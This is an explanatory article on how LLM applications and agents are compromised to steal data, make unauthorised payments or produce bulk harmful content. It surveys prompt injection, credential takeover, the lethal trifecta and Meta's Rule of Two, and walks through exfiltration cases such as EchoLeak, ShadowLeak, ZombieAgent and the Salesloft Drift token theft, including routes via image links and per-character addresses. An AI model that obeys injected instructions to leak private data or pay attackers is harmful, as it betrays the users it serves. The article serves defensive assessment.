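# Severe harm through compromised LLM applications: data theft, unauthorised payments and bulk harmful content

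## What a compromised LLM application is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM application is a product that collects what a user types, adds other text, sends it all to an LLM and does something with the reply. Examples include customer-service chatbots, mailbox assistants and travel-booking services. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, treat an agent as an LLM application whose model has a goal and some freedom in how to reach it. An agent chooses and carries out actions over several steps through tools, which are functions that the model can call, for example to search email, open a web page or send a payment.

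An application is compromised when someone without authorisation influences how it behaves or what it can access. Most compromises are minor, such as a stranger getting a shop's chatbot to write a rude poem, which briefly embarrasses the shop. Compromises are much worse when an attacker extracts users' data, moves money without the user's consent, or uses the application to produce harmful content in bulk. Correcting the output afterwards does little about these harms, because the data, money or content has already left the application.

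A wrong answer differs from a compromise because it does harm when someone relies on it, and a person can usually check it first. An application can also make an expensive error without being compromised, as when an agent misreads a request and orders forty chairs instead of four. Zhang and colleagues keep these problems separate in their list of fourteen threat categories, where misinformation and model drift (a change in behaviour as inputs or data sources shift over time) have their own entries alongside prompt injection and data leakage. The distinction matters for estimating losses because an attacker looks for the worst thing the application permits and then repeats it. A low error rate in normal use is therefore weak evidence about losses under attack.

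### How the application assembles its context

The model receives all its input at a given moment as one text, called the context. The developer writes system instructions, for example to answer only questions about orders. The application adds the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and any documents it has retrieved.

Zhang and colleagues break a typical exchange into eight stages. The user sends a request. A coordinating program, the client, retrieves a list of available tools, then sends the request and the list to the model, which may also draw on a document store or memory. The model returns a draft and a plan of tool calls. The client runs the calls, assembles a new, longer context from the results, gets the final answer from the model and delivers it to the user. Agents can repeat the middle stages many times, and each repetition can bring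 in more text from outside.

When an LLM application sends an email or pays a bill, the model produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in the parameters, and ordinary software executes that request with credentials the software holds. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that the system has to settle whose authority an action rests on when the tool is invoked. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of these tools take actions.

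Developers label the parts of the context with role tags, which mark whether a passage is a system instruction, came from the user or was returned by a tool, and training teaches the model to rank them. But the tags sit in the same stream of text as everything else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine can never run the input as a command. An LLM has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far.

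Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how role tags affect a model's internal activations. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, on passages that differed only in their tags, so that it could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's. The style of the text affected the result more than the tags did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least role confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

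Models still have some ability to tell data from instructions, but it is unreliable. In one of the paper's agent tests, ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, against which they succeeded 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance mostly to memorised patterns of attack, which would explain why success rates jump when the attack is unfamiliar.

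### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison recalls coining the term prompt injection for this mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. In direct prompt injection, text typed by the user changes the application's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a security foundation's widely used list of LLM weaknesses, includes accidental cases, since a user can enter such text unintentionally.

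*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that retrieves text will also retrieve text that an attacker wrote for it, and they demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications that ran on GPT-4. Without touching the application, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email, a code repository or a document that the application indexes. The instructions take effect when somebody else's ordinary request brings them into the context. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV that directs a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it, and the recruiter may notice nothing odd despite not having been careless.

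A jailbreak instead targets the model's safety training, getting the model to produce material that its maker trained it to refuse. OWASP classes jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, while Willison (2024) complained that people confuse the two terms. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* (maxime.sh) quotes his definitions, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. His distinction is more useful for judging an application because it reflects who gets hurt. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user, and the harm falls on third parties or the company, whereas the victim of indirect injection is usually the user.

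### Two routes to compromise

Applications use credentials to prove that they are allowed to access other services. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify which account to charge and what to allow. An OAuth token is a string that a service issues after a user clicks "allow". It lets an application act on that user's account, within a stated scope, without the password. Many of these are bearer credentials, which means that anyone who has one can use it.

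An attacker can hijack the model or take over the credentials. A hijacked model follows the attacker's injected instructions while its credentials stay with their owner. In a credential takeover, the attacker holds the keys, tokens or accounts and operates the application, or its connections, directly. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) makes the same distinction in its threat model and describes the hijack as follows: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

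Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping assistant to 400 small firms. Each firm connects its mailbox and accounting system, and the company stores the resulting OAuth tokens. One attacker emails a firm an invoice containing text that directs the assistant to send out the firm's customer list. Another attacker breaks into the company and copies the tokens.

| | Poisoned invoice (hijacked model) | Copied token store (credential takeover) |
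|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Some of the text in one firm's context. The theft works only if the model follows it and the assistant has a tool that can send the list out. | Everything the tokens permit, whatever the model would have done. |
| Victims at once | One firm. The attacker can send the invoice to all 400, but each attempt succeeds or fails separately. | All 400 firms. |
| What the logs show | The assistant making a normal kind of call, under its own identity, from its usual servers. Only a record of what the model read ties the call to the invoice. | Nothing in the assistant's logs, because the model never ran. The accounting system's logs show valid tokens, perhaps from an unfamiliar address and in unusual volume. |

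In 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens held by Drift, a chat product from the supplier Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. A customer can lose data this way even if it has configured its own systems correctly.

The contrast in scale has exceptions. A poisoned page that thousands of assistants retrieve can hijack many of them, and Greshake and colleagues described injections that spread from mailbox to mailbox like a worm. A stolen password may open only one person's account. A hijack can also turn into a takeover. In one test by Ye and colleagues, agents leaked a .env file, where developers commonly keep API keys.

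Either route can lead to any of the three severe outcomes, but in known cases the two have tended to lead to different ones. A hijack led the trading agent Bankr to make a transfer after a post by the chatbot Grok. The group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-2139 used stolen access to paid models to produce illicit images.

The bottom row of the table implies that a log listing only tool calls will not reveal a hijack. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the raw prompt, the identity and origin of each retrieved document, and the tool outputs. David C also recommends recording failed tool calls, reasoning that an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right.

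Common development frameworks do little about either route by default. Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular kits for building agents, and found no built-in protection in any of them against a manipulated agent or a replayed token. The MCP authorisation standard gave partial protection against replay and none against manipulation. Both researchers work for a company that sells such protection, and they ran only LangGraph, assessing the others by inspecting code or reading the specification. The finding is unsurprising, since none of these kits is presented as an authorisation system.

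### The confused deputy

A hijacked model is an example of a "confused deputy", a term security engineers used long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user gave the name of the billing file as the destination for some debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

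No single step was faulty. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its installation and the user who invoked it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf.

An LLM application has the same problem with more parties. Surapani and colleagues note that the user who asks, the agent that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. A valid token proves that the agent may call the service, but not that anyone entitled to this particular action wanted it.

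*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a case that needs no outside attacker or hidden text. An employee who is not allowed to read the HR database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which is allowed to read it, fetches the salaries. Checking the user's own permissions before each query would prevent this, but it would not stop an attack through an email containing malicious instructions, because the attacker uses the mailbox owner's legitimate permission to read and send mail.

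Hardy's fix was to have the user give the compiler the right to write to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler never uses its own authority by mistake. David C doubts that LLMs, which he calls "inherently confusable", can be fixed as completely. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of confusion, and considering not using an LLM where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

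### What the model adds to an existing weakness

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that attackers usually use the model to reach a weakness that the application already had. In one case they document, a shop's public chatbot looked up orders by number and gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses, because the system behind it never checked whether the person asking owned the order. A plain web form without that check would have leaked the same records. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and nothing limited the number of lookups.

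To test one such weakness, they built TicketOracle, a concert-information site with an assistant whose only tool fetches any web address the model supplies. An administrative interface with user records runs on the same machine and accepts requests only from that machine, so the assistant can reach it but outsiders cannot. The site is deliberately vulnerable to server-side request forgery, a known web attack in which an attacker gets a server to make requests that the attacker could not make directly.

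In four scenarios, the attacker typed into the chat, trying to find out which services were running, read user records, delete users or events, or trigger a change through an address that returns an empty reply (the "blind" request). In the fifth, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and an innocent user then asked about the concert. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran ten trials per scenario on seven models in April 2026. They tested the planted review with both a plain system prompt and a hardened one that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The numbers are successful attacks out of ten.

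| Model | Probing services | Reading records | Deleting data | Blind request | Planted review, plain prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
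| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hardened prompt also stopped all four typed attacks on every model. But its list of permitted addresses was only text, and no code enforced it, so it protected the site only as far as each model complied. Llama 3.3 did worse with the hardened prompt, but its rise from six to ten is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed the planted review to get around the new rules.

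All ten trials of a scenario took place in one conversation, and each reply became part of the context for the next, so a score of 10 is closer to one repeated observation than to ten independent ones. The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from simple attacks that nobody tuned against those models, so they don't show how the models would handle tuned attacks.

The table shows that the choice of model can determine whether a given flaw gets exploited, since the application was identical in every row and the number of successful attacks ranged from none to all five. It doesn't show how often the model merely passes an attack on to a flaw elsewhere in the application, because the experimenters planted the flaw themselves. They recommend checking each address in code rather than in the prompt, which would very likely have blocked all five attacks on all seven models, but they did not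 test this.

The argument also fits some applications better than others. A mail assistant that is allowed to read every message and write to any address can leak a mailbox even if its code has no errors. One can call those permissions the existing weakness, but they are also part of what the customer bought, and a patch that removed them would remove some of the product's functions.

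## Working out which severe harms an application can cause

Since ordinary permissions can be enough to cause severe harm, an assessor has to look at how they combine. It helps to assume that the model will at some point follow an attacker's text. Steve Wilson, who founded the list of LLM risks that OWASP (2026) updated in August, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what it can access and do. Testing can measure how often a particular model follows an attacker's text, but whether doing so could empty a mailbox or a bank account depends on what the developer has connected to the model.

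### Four lists and a trace

The assessor begins by writing down the application's parts.

1. Every input, and who can write to it. An input is untrusted if anyone besides the user and the developer can put text there. A mailbox is untrusted because strangers can send mail to it. Tool descriptions, replies from other agents and saved notes also belong on the list, since a note may summarise a page that an attacker wrote.
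2. Every data store the model can read and every tool it can call. The credentials determine what goes on this list, whatever the product description says. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool that should read one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everybody's. In another of its examples, developers try out a tool, choose a better one and leave the old one available to the model.
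3. Every outbound channel. Sending mail is an obvious one. Willison adds any web request, including one that loads an image, and any link that the user might click.
4. Every credential, with who holds it, what it permits and which limits the issuing service enforces. A spending limit that exists only in the system prompt doesn't count.

The assessor then works backwards from each harmful action to find whose text could be in the model's context when it chooses the details of that action. For example, if a stranger's text could be in the context when the model fills in the payee and amount of a payment, the stranger could cause an unauthorised payment unless a person or code outside the model blocks it.

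An attack path can run through several tools over several days. A web page the model reads on Monday can influence a note it saves, and that note can be in its context when it makes a payment on Friday. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists this kind of memory poisoning among the ten main risks for agents. A review limited to what the model reads in the payment session would miss the web page.

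### The conditions for each harm

An attacker can extract data through a hijacked model when the application has the three features Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the model fetch the private data and send it out. Willison lists attacks of this type on over a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel, which is easier than making the model ignore the instructions.

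A vendor can do this only for its own product. A user who connects a mail tool from one company to a browsing tool from another may create the trifecta even though neither tool has it alone. Sometimes a single tool is enough. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed the private material.

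An attacker can cause an unauthorised payment only if they can influence the payment, the application has authority to make it, and no independent check covers the payee and amount. The attacker doesn't need prompt injection to influence a payment. An agent that pays invoices may pay a forged one with the wrong bank details, even though the invoice contains no instructions to the model. A check is independent if it compares the payment with something the attacker can't write to, such as a list of approved suppliers held by the bank. Asking the user to confirm also works if the confirmation screen takes the payee and amount from the payment system. If the model writes the summary that the user approves, the attacker may have influenced the summary too.

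An attacker can produce harmful content in bulk if the application has the capacity to generate it, filters it weakly or not at all, and doesn't effectively limit how much one person can generate. The attacker is often a customer. A limit of 100 messages a day per account still allows 100,000 a day from someone who can open 1,000 accounts. If the application can also send or publish what it writes, the attacker can use it to distribute the content too, but the content can do harm without that because the attacker can copy it elsewhere.

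Credential takeover makes several of these conditions unnecessary:

| Harm | Conditions when the attacker works through the application | Conditions when the attacker holds the credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Untrusted input, private data, an outbound channel | Credentials that can read the data. The service sends it straight to the attacker. |
| Unauthorised payment | Attacker influence, payment authority, no independent check of payee and amount | Credentials that can move money, and no check that the payment service enforces separately |
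| Bulk harmful content | Generation capacity, weak or absent filtering, no effective limit on volume or identity | A key to a capable model, weak filtering by the model's provider, and no effective limit on that key |

The application's own filters and quotas don't restrict the use of a stolen model key, because the attacker sends requests directly to the provider. Checking the customer's identity at sign-up doesn't help either, because the requests appear to come from the legitimate customer. Controls at the provider, the bank or the mail service can still work.

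### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harmful actions other than theft. It defines three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] the agent can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] the agent can change state or communicate externally

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and should require human approval or another reliable means of validation.

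Meta illustrates the rule with a mail assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let the assistant process mail only from trusted senders (leaving B and C), run it without sensitive data (leaving A and C), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft (leaving A and B). Restricting senders is probably the weakest of these options in practice, because a trusted friend can forward an attacker's text without noticing it, and an attacker can take over the friend's account.

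An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, permanently loses the ability to communicate, and then gains access to internal systems. The injected text is still in the context, but the agent can't send stolen data out. Meta mentions only communication here, but property C also includes changing state, so an agent that could still delete internal records after the switch would have all three properties.

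### Two hard cases

An assistant that reads a user's mail and answers questions about it can have an outbound channel that a developer could easily overlook, even if it has no tool for sending anything. If its replies can contain links, a hijacked model can write private information into the text of a web address, and the information reaches the attacker's server when the user clicks. If the address is for an image, the user may not even need to click, because the software that displays the reply fetches the image automatically.

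*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes how the security firm Aim Labs used an email to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail, through the output Copilot displayed. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions and had restricted links and images to approved destinations. The classifier missed the email, the link filter didn't cover every format, and one approved address could forward requests elsewhere. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

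Both rules classify this assistant correctly as long as the assessor treats displaying a link as external communication. Meta evidently does, since its hypothetical travel assistant may visit only addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones the agent constructed. An assessor who looks only for tools with "send" in their names will get the wrong answer from either rule. Browsing is also easy to overlook. Willison relays a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a poisoned web page got Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and leak them by opening a malicious site.

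An agent that buys research articles might search the web and pay from a wallet containing $300, with no access to mail, files or the user's history. Without private data the trifecta is incomplete, and Willison's rule correctly implies that nobody can use the agent to steal private data. But a web page could still direct the agent to spend the money on a worthless article from the attacker, which the rule was never meant to cover.

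Under the Rule of Two, whether the agent needs supervision depends on how one reads B. The agent processes untrusted pages (A) and its payments change state (C). B covers "sensitive systems or private data", and a funded wallet is surely a sensitive system. On that reading, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. If B means only private data, the agent has two properties and passes. Meta's examples support the first reading, since the travel assistant has to ask for confirmation before paying a deposit. But Meta never defines a sensitive system, and its diagram, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces it, labels every combination of two properties "Safe". An assessor should therefore count any funded wallet under both B and C.

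Neither rule covers bulk harmful content. A public chatbot that only writes text, with no access to private data or tools, passes both even if it will produce scam letters in bulk. Meta states that its rule is insufficient against "proliferation of spam" and against attackers who gain capability from the agent. Neither rule covers stolen credentials either. Meta's hypothetical internal coding agent passes because it reads only trusted material, but it can change production systems, and anyone who copied its credentials might be able to do the same.

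### The corresponding OWASP categories

Security teams often record risks under OWASP's headings, which only partly match the conditions above. OWASP maintains one list for LLM applications and, since December 2025, another for agentic applications.

Prompt injection, first on the 2026 LLM list, is a way for an attacker to gain influence. Agent goal hijack, ASI01 on the agentic list, is the effect of that influence on an agent. Malicious content alters the agent's "objectives or decision path", in the words of TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give EchoLeak as their example. Both entries therefore correspond to untrusted input or attacker influence, and an application can be open to both yet unable to cause severe harm.

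Most of what an attacker can achieve falls under excessive agency, which was LLM06 in the 2025 edition and is now third. OWASP attributes it to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. Its example is a mail assistant that only needs to summarise messages but has a tool that can also send them. The developer could use a read-only mail tool, obtain a read-only OAuth token, or require the user to press "send" on every message. A payment agent has excessive autonomy if there is no independent check on the payments it makes.

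Whether a function is "excessive" depends on what the application is for. An assistant that customers buy to answer their mail and pay their bills has no excessive functions, yet it can meet every condition for theft and unauthorised payment. The assessor should therefore compare its permissions with those conditions as well as with its purpose.

The other two matches are looser. Identity and privilege abuse, ASI03 on the agentic list, includes leaked credentials, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe agents that use them to exceed their intended scope, whereas a thief may never run the agent. SC Media's list of the ten entries for 2026 has no separate entry for bulk content. The nearest is unbounded consumption, now sixth, which concerns uncontrolled use of the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists its consequences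 as disrupted service, unsustainable costs and copying of the model. OWASP's remedy, a quota on requests from each source, would also limit harmful content.

The rankings give little information about a particular application. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible but hard to check, and the counts would also be low if attackers had easier methods.

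### A personal assistant, worked through

Suppose a company offers an assistant to 10,000 people. It reads and sends mail, searches the web, and pays for things from a wallet that holds up to £500. Payments of £200 or less go through without the user's confirmation. Anyone can open an account with an email address, and the company sets no limit on how much text a user generates. The lists look like this:

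| Part | Who can write to it | What the model can do | Outbound channel | Credential and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The user | Read the conversation, reply with links | A link the user clicks | The user's login |
| Mailbox | Anyone who has the address | Read all mail, send to anyone | Sent mail | OAuth token for reading and sending |
| Web | Anyone with a website | Search, open any page | The address of a page it opens | The company's search key |
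| Wallet | Sellers, through receipts | Pay anyone, read past payments | The payment reference | Wallet key, with the £200 and £500 limits |
| Saved notes | The model, drawing on anything it has read | Read and add notes | None | The company's database login |
| Model service | The company | Generate text | None | API key with a monthly budget, provider's filters |

All three harms are possible. An attacker can steal data because the assistant has the full trifecta: a stranger's email enters the context when the user asks for a summary of new messages, the mailbox contains private data, and the model can send that data out by email. The same email could contain a forged invoice for £180, which the assistant can pay without asking anyone. To produce harmful content in bulk, the attacker can open accounts and request scam letters. The company has no filter of its own, so only the model's refusals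 and the provider's filters could block these requests, and this example assumes both are weak.

The next table removes or restricts one capability at a time, leaving everything else as it was.

| Change | Data extraction | Unauthorised payment | Bulk harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mailbox | Mail is safe, but notes, chats and payment history can leave through page requests | Yes, through a web page | Yes, but the assistant can't mail it |
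| Mailbox can read but not send | Yes, through page requests, links or payment references | Yes | Yes, but the assistant can't mail it |
| No web access | Yes, by mail | Yes, through an emailed invoice | Yes |
| No wallet | Yes | Not directly | Yes |
| Wallet provider makes the user confirm every payee and amount | Yes | Only if the user approves without checking | Yes |
| Verified identity and a low daily limit per person | Yes | Yes | Only in small amounts |

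Removing web access has little effect because the mailbox is already an untrusted input, a store of private data and an outbound channel. Data extraction also remains possible without the ability to send mail, partly because a hijacked model can use the wallet to make a small payment to the attacker and put private information in the payment reference.

The entry in the wallet row is "not directly" because the mailbox may give an attacker a way to reach money through other accounts. In Willison's example, a malicious email asks the assistant to forward password-reset messages. An attacker might use one of those messages to get into a shopping account that has a saved card.

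Under Meta's rule, the assistant starts with all three properties and still has all three if it loses any one of the mailbox, web access or the wallet, so removing one of these tools would not make it suitable for unsupervised use. The risk of bulk harmful content also remains, because an assistant has to generate text to be useful. The company can reduce that harm only through filtering and limits.

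Suppose instead that an attacker breaks into the company's server and copies the mailbox tokens, the wallet keys and the API key. As with the bookkeeping company's tokens, a single theft gives the attacker access to every customer's mailbox. Removing web access would not prevent this, and removing the mailbox feature would help only if the company also revoked the tokens. Confirmation by the wallet provider would still protect the money, but confirmation on the assistant's own screen would not, because the attacker could use the wallet keys directly.

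The lists go out of date when a user connects something new. A calendar, for instance, may accept invitations from strangers, which makes it an untrusted input. It can also carry data out through invitations sent to outside addresses. Adding a calendar to the version of the assistant that can't send mail would therefore give it a new way to send messages.

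## Judging whether user data can be extracted

An application that combines private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel can leak data, but an assessor still has to work out how a theft would happen and how much data it would take. A theft through a hijacked model has three stages. The attacker's text enters the application (entry), the model brings private data into the same context (retrieval), and the data leaves through an outbound channel (exit). Blocking any one stage stops the theft. An attacker with stolen credentials doesn't need these stages and can request the data directly from the service.

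### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' disclosure. The attacker is an outsider who can't log in to Copilot and can only send an employee an email. Copilot can read whatever mail and files the employee can read, and the employee sometimes asks it to summarise recent messages or find information about a project. The attack is "zero-click" because it needs nothing from the employee beyond that ordinary use.

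At entry, the email got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like a business request to its human recipient.

Retrieval had little protection. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot's search could pull the outsider's email into the same context as internal documents, and the email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive details. Reddy and Gujral count this as a breach of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. Among other fixes, they propose marking outside content with tags and telling the model never to follow commands inside them. That looks weak if Ye and colleagues are right that a passage's style affects a model more than its tags do. Keeping outside mail out of any context that contains internal files would work much better. Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of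 external communications, though a restricted assistant will sometimes miss a relevant message.

Copilot couldn't send email, so the data had to leave in the answer it displayed. Microsoft's filter missed one link format, but a link would have leaked data only if the employee clicked it. An image loads automatically, so it needed no click, but it had to come from an approved domain. One approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the attacker could route the stolen data through that service. An assessor who finds a list of approved destinations should check whether any of them forwards requests or lets outsiders read what it receives.

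The email also told Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen a normal answer, perhaps with a broken image.

Aim Labs had a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, but outsiders can't easily check this because a victim would have noticed little. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. This refers to Aim Labs' demonstration that the theft worked on a live product, and there is no known victim. The case is therefore strong evidence that such a theft is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

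### New exits after each repair

In June 2025 the security firm Radware reported a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, to OpenAI. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that writes reports from many sources, when the user had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions got the agent to collect personal details from other messages, put them into a web address and open it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent's browser runs, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it.

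OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address, so it could open a link only exactly as received. Radware then found a way around this, which it called ZombieAgent. The attacker supplies a set of complete web addresses, each standing for one character, and the agent spells out the data by opening them in order. Radware also showed that an attacker could plant instructions in ChatGPT's saved memory, so the leak continued in later conversations. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appear in a well-known public index or the user has put them in the chat.

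Reprompt, an attack that the security firm Varonis found against the consumer version of Copilot, started differently, with a link to Copilot that contained a prompt. Copilot ran the prompt when the page opened, so the victim only had to click once on a genuine Microsoft link. Copilot's protection against leaks covered only its first attempt at an action, and the attacker's server could send more instructions during the conversation. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, was not affected.

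Miggo Security found a flaw in Google's assistant Gemini that let an attacker extract calendar data without any web request. The attacker sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many companies' configurations.

| Case | Product | How the data left | Repair |
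|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An image address, through an approved Microsoft service | Microsoft, May 2025, four months after the report |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | The address of a page that the agent opened | OpenAI, August 2025, about two months after the report |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT with connected accounts | A sequence of prepared addresses | OpenAI, December 2025, under three months after the report |
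| Reprompt | Copilot, consumer version | Requests to the attacker's server | Microsoft, January 2026, over four months after the report |
| Gemini calendar flaw | Google Gemini | A new calendar event | Google, before Miggo published in January 2026 |

All five are researchers' demonstrations, and no real theft through any of them is known. The vendors fixed all five, mostly by blocking a particular route for getting data out, so a patch is a poor reason to rule out an application. Unless the design isolates untrusted text from private data, the assessor should expect someone to find another route and should ask how much an attacker could take before the vendor blocked it. Judging by the table, a fix could take months even when the finder reports the flaw immediately.

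How much data an attacker can extract depends partly on how much an exit can carry. Suppose one web address holds 2,000 characters and a mailbox contains 10,000 messages of 900 characters each. Copying the mailbox would take at least 4,500 requests, and the hijacked model would have to read every message. At one character per request, as in ZombieAgent, it would take nine million requests. A 20-character password fits in a single address, or takes 20 requests at one character each. A narrow exit therefore protects most of a mailbox fairly well but hardly protects credentials, and a stolen credential may give the attacker a way to extract much more data.

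### Salesloft Drift: mass theft with stolen tokens

The theft from customers of Drift, Salesloft's chat product, was real and far larger than anything in the table. Customers had connected Drift to other services, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep customer and sales records. Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. Salesloft later reported that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

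*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group Google tracks as UNC6395 used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. The thieves first counted the records for accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported them. One query retrieved user details including names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another retrieved up to 10,000 support cases at once. A hijacked assistant that leaked data through web addresses would need thousands of requests to move that much text.

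Larsen and colleagues think the group mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the thieves searched it for passwords, Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because people paste credentials into them when they ask for help. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the text stolen from it, but saw no suspicious use of them.

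Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Salesloft then believed that customers who hadn't connected Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

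Larsen told reporters that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure includes organisations the thieves may have reached, so the number with confirmed losses could be smaller.

The thieves sent Salesforce ordinary queries with valid tokens, so they did not need to deceive a model or exploit a flaw in Salesforce. They would have obtained the same records even if the chatbot had been perfectly resistant to prompt injection. The theft was so large because one supplier held working tokens for hundreds of organisations, with enough access to export entire categories of records. An assessor should therefore examine a supplier's token store separately from the behaviour of its model.

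### What a model provider can leak

Data can also leak from the company that runs the model. The model service receives every context in full, including any mail the assistant has just read, so someone inside the provider can copy the data without compromising the application. The inventory of the 10,000-user assistant doesn't capture this risk. It lists no outbound channel for the model service because a hijacked model can't use that service to send anything to an attacker.

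HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led a test of whether user data can be extracted between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three provider breaches, prompt theft and ignored Zero Data Retention settings. Under Zero Data Retention, a provider promises not to routinely store prompts or responses after processing a request.

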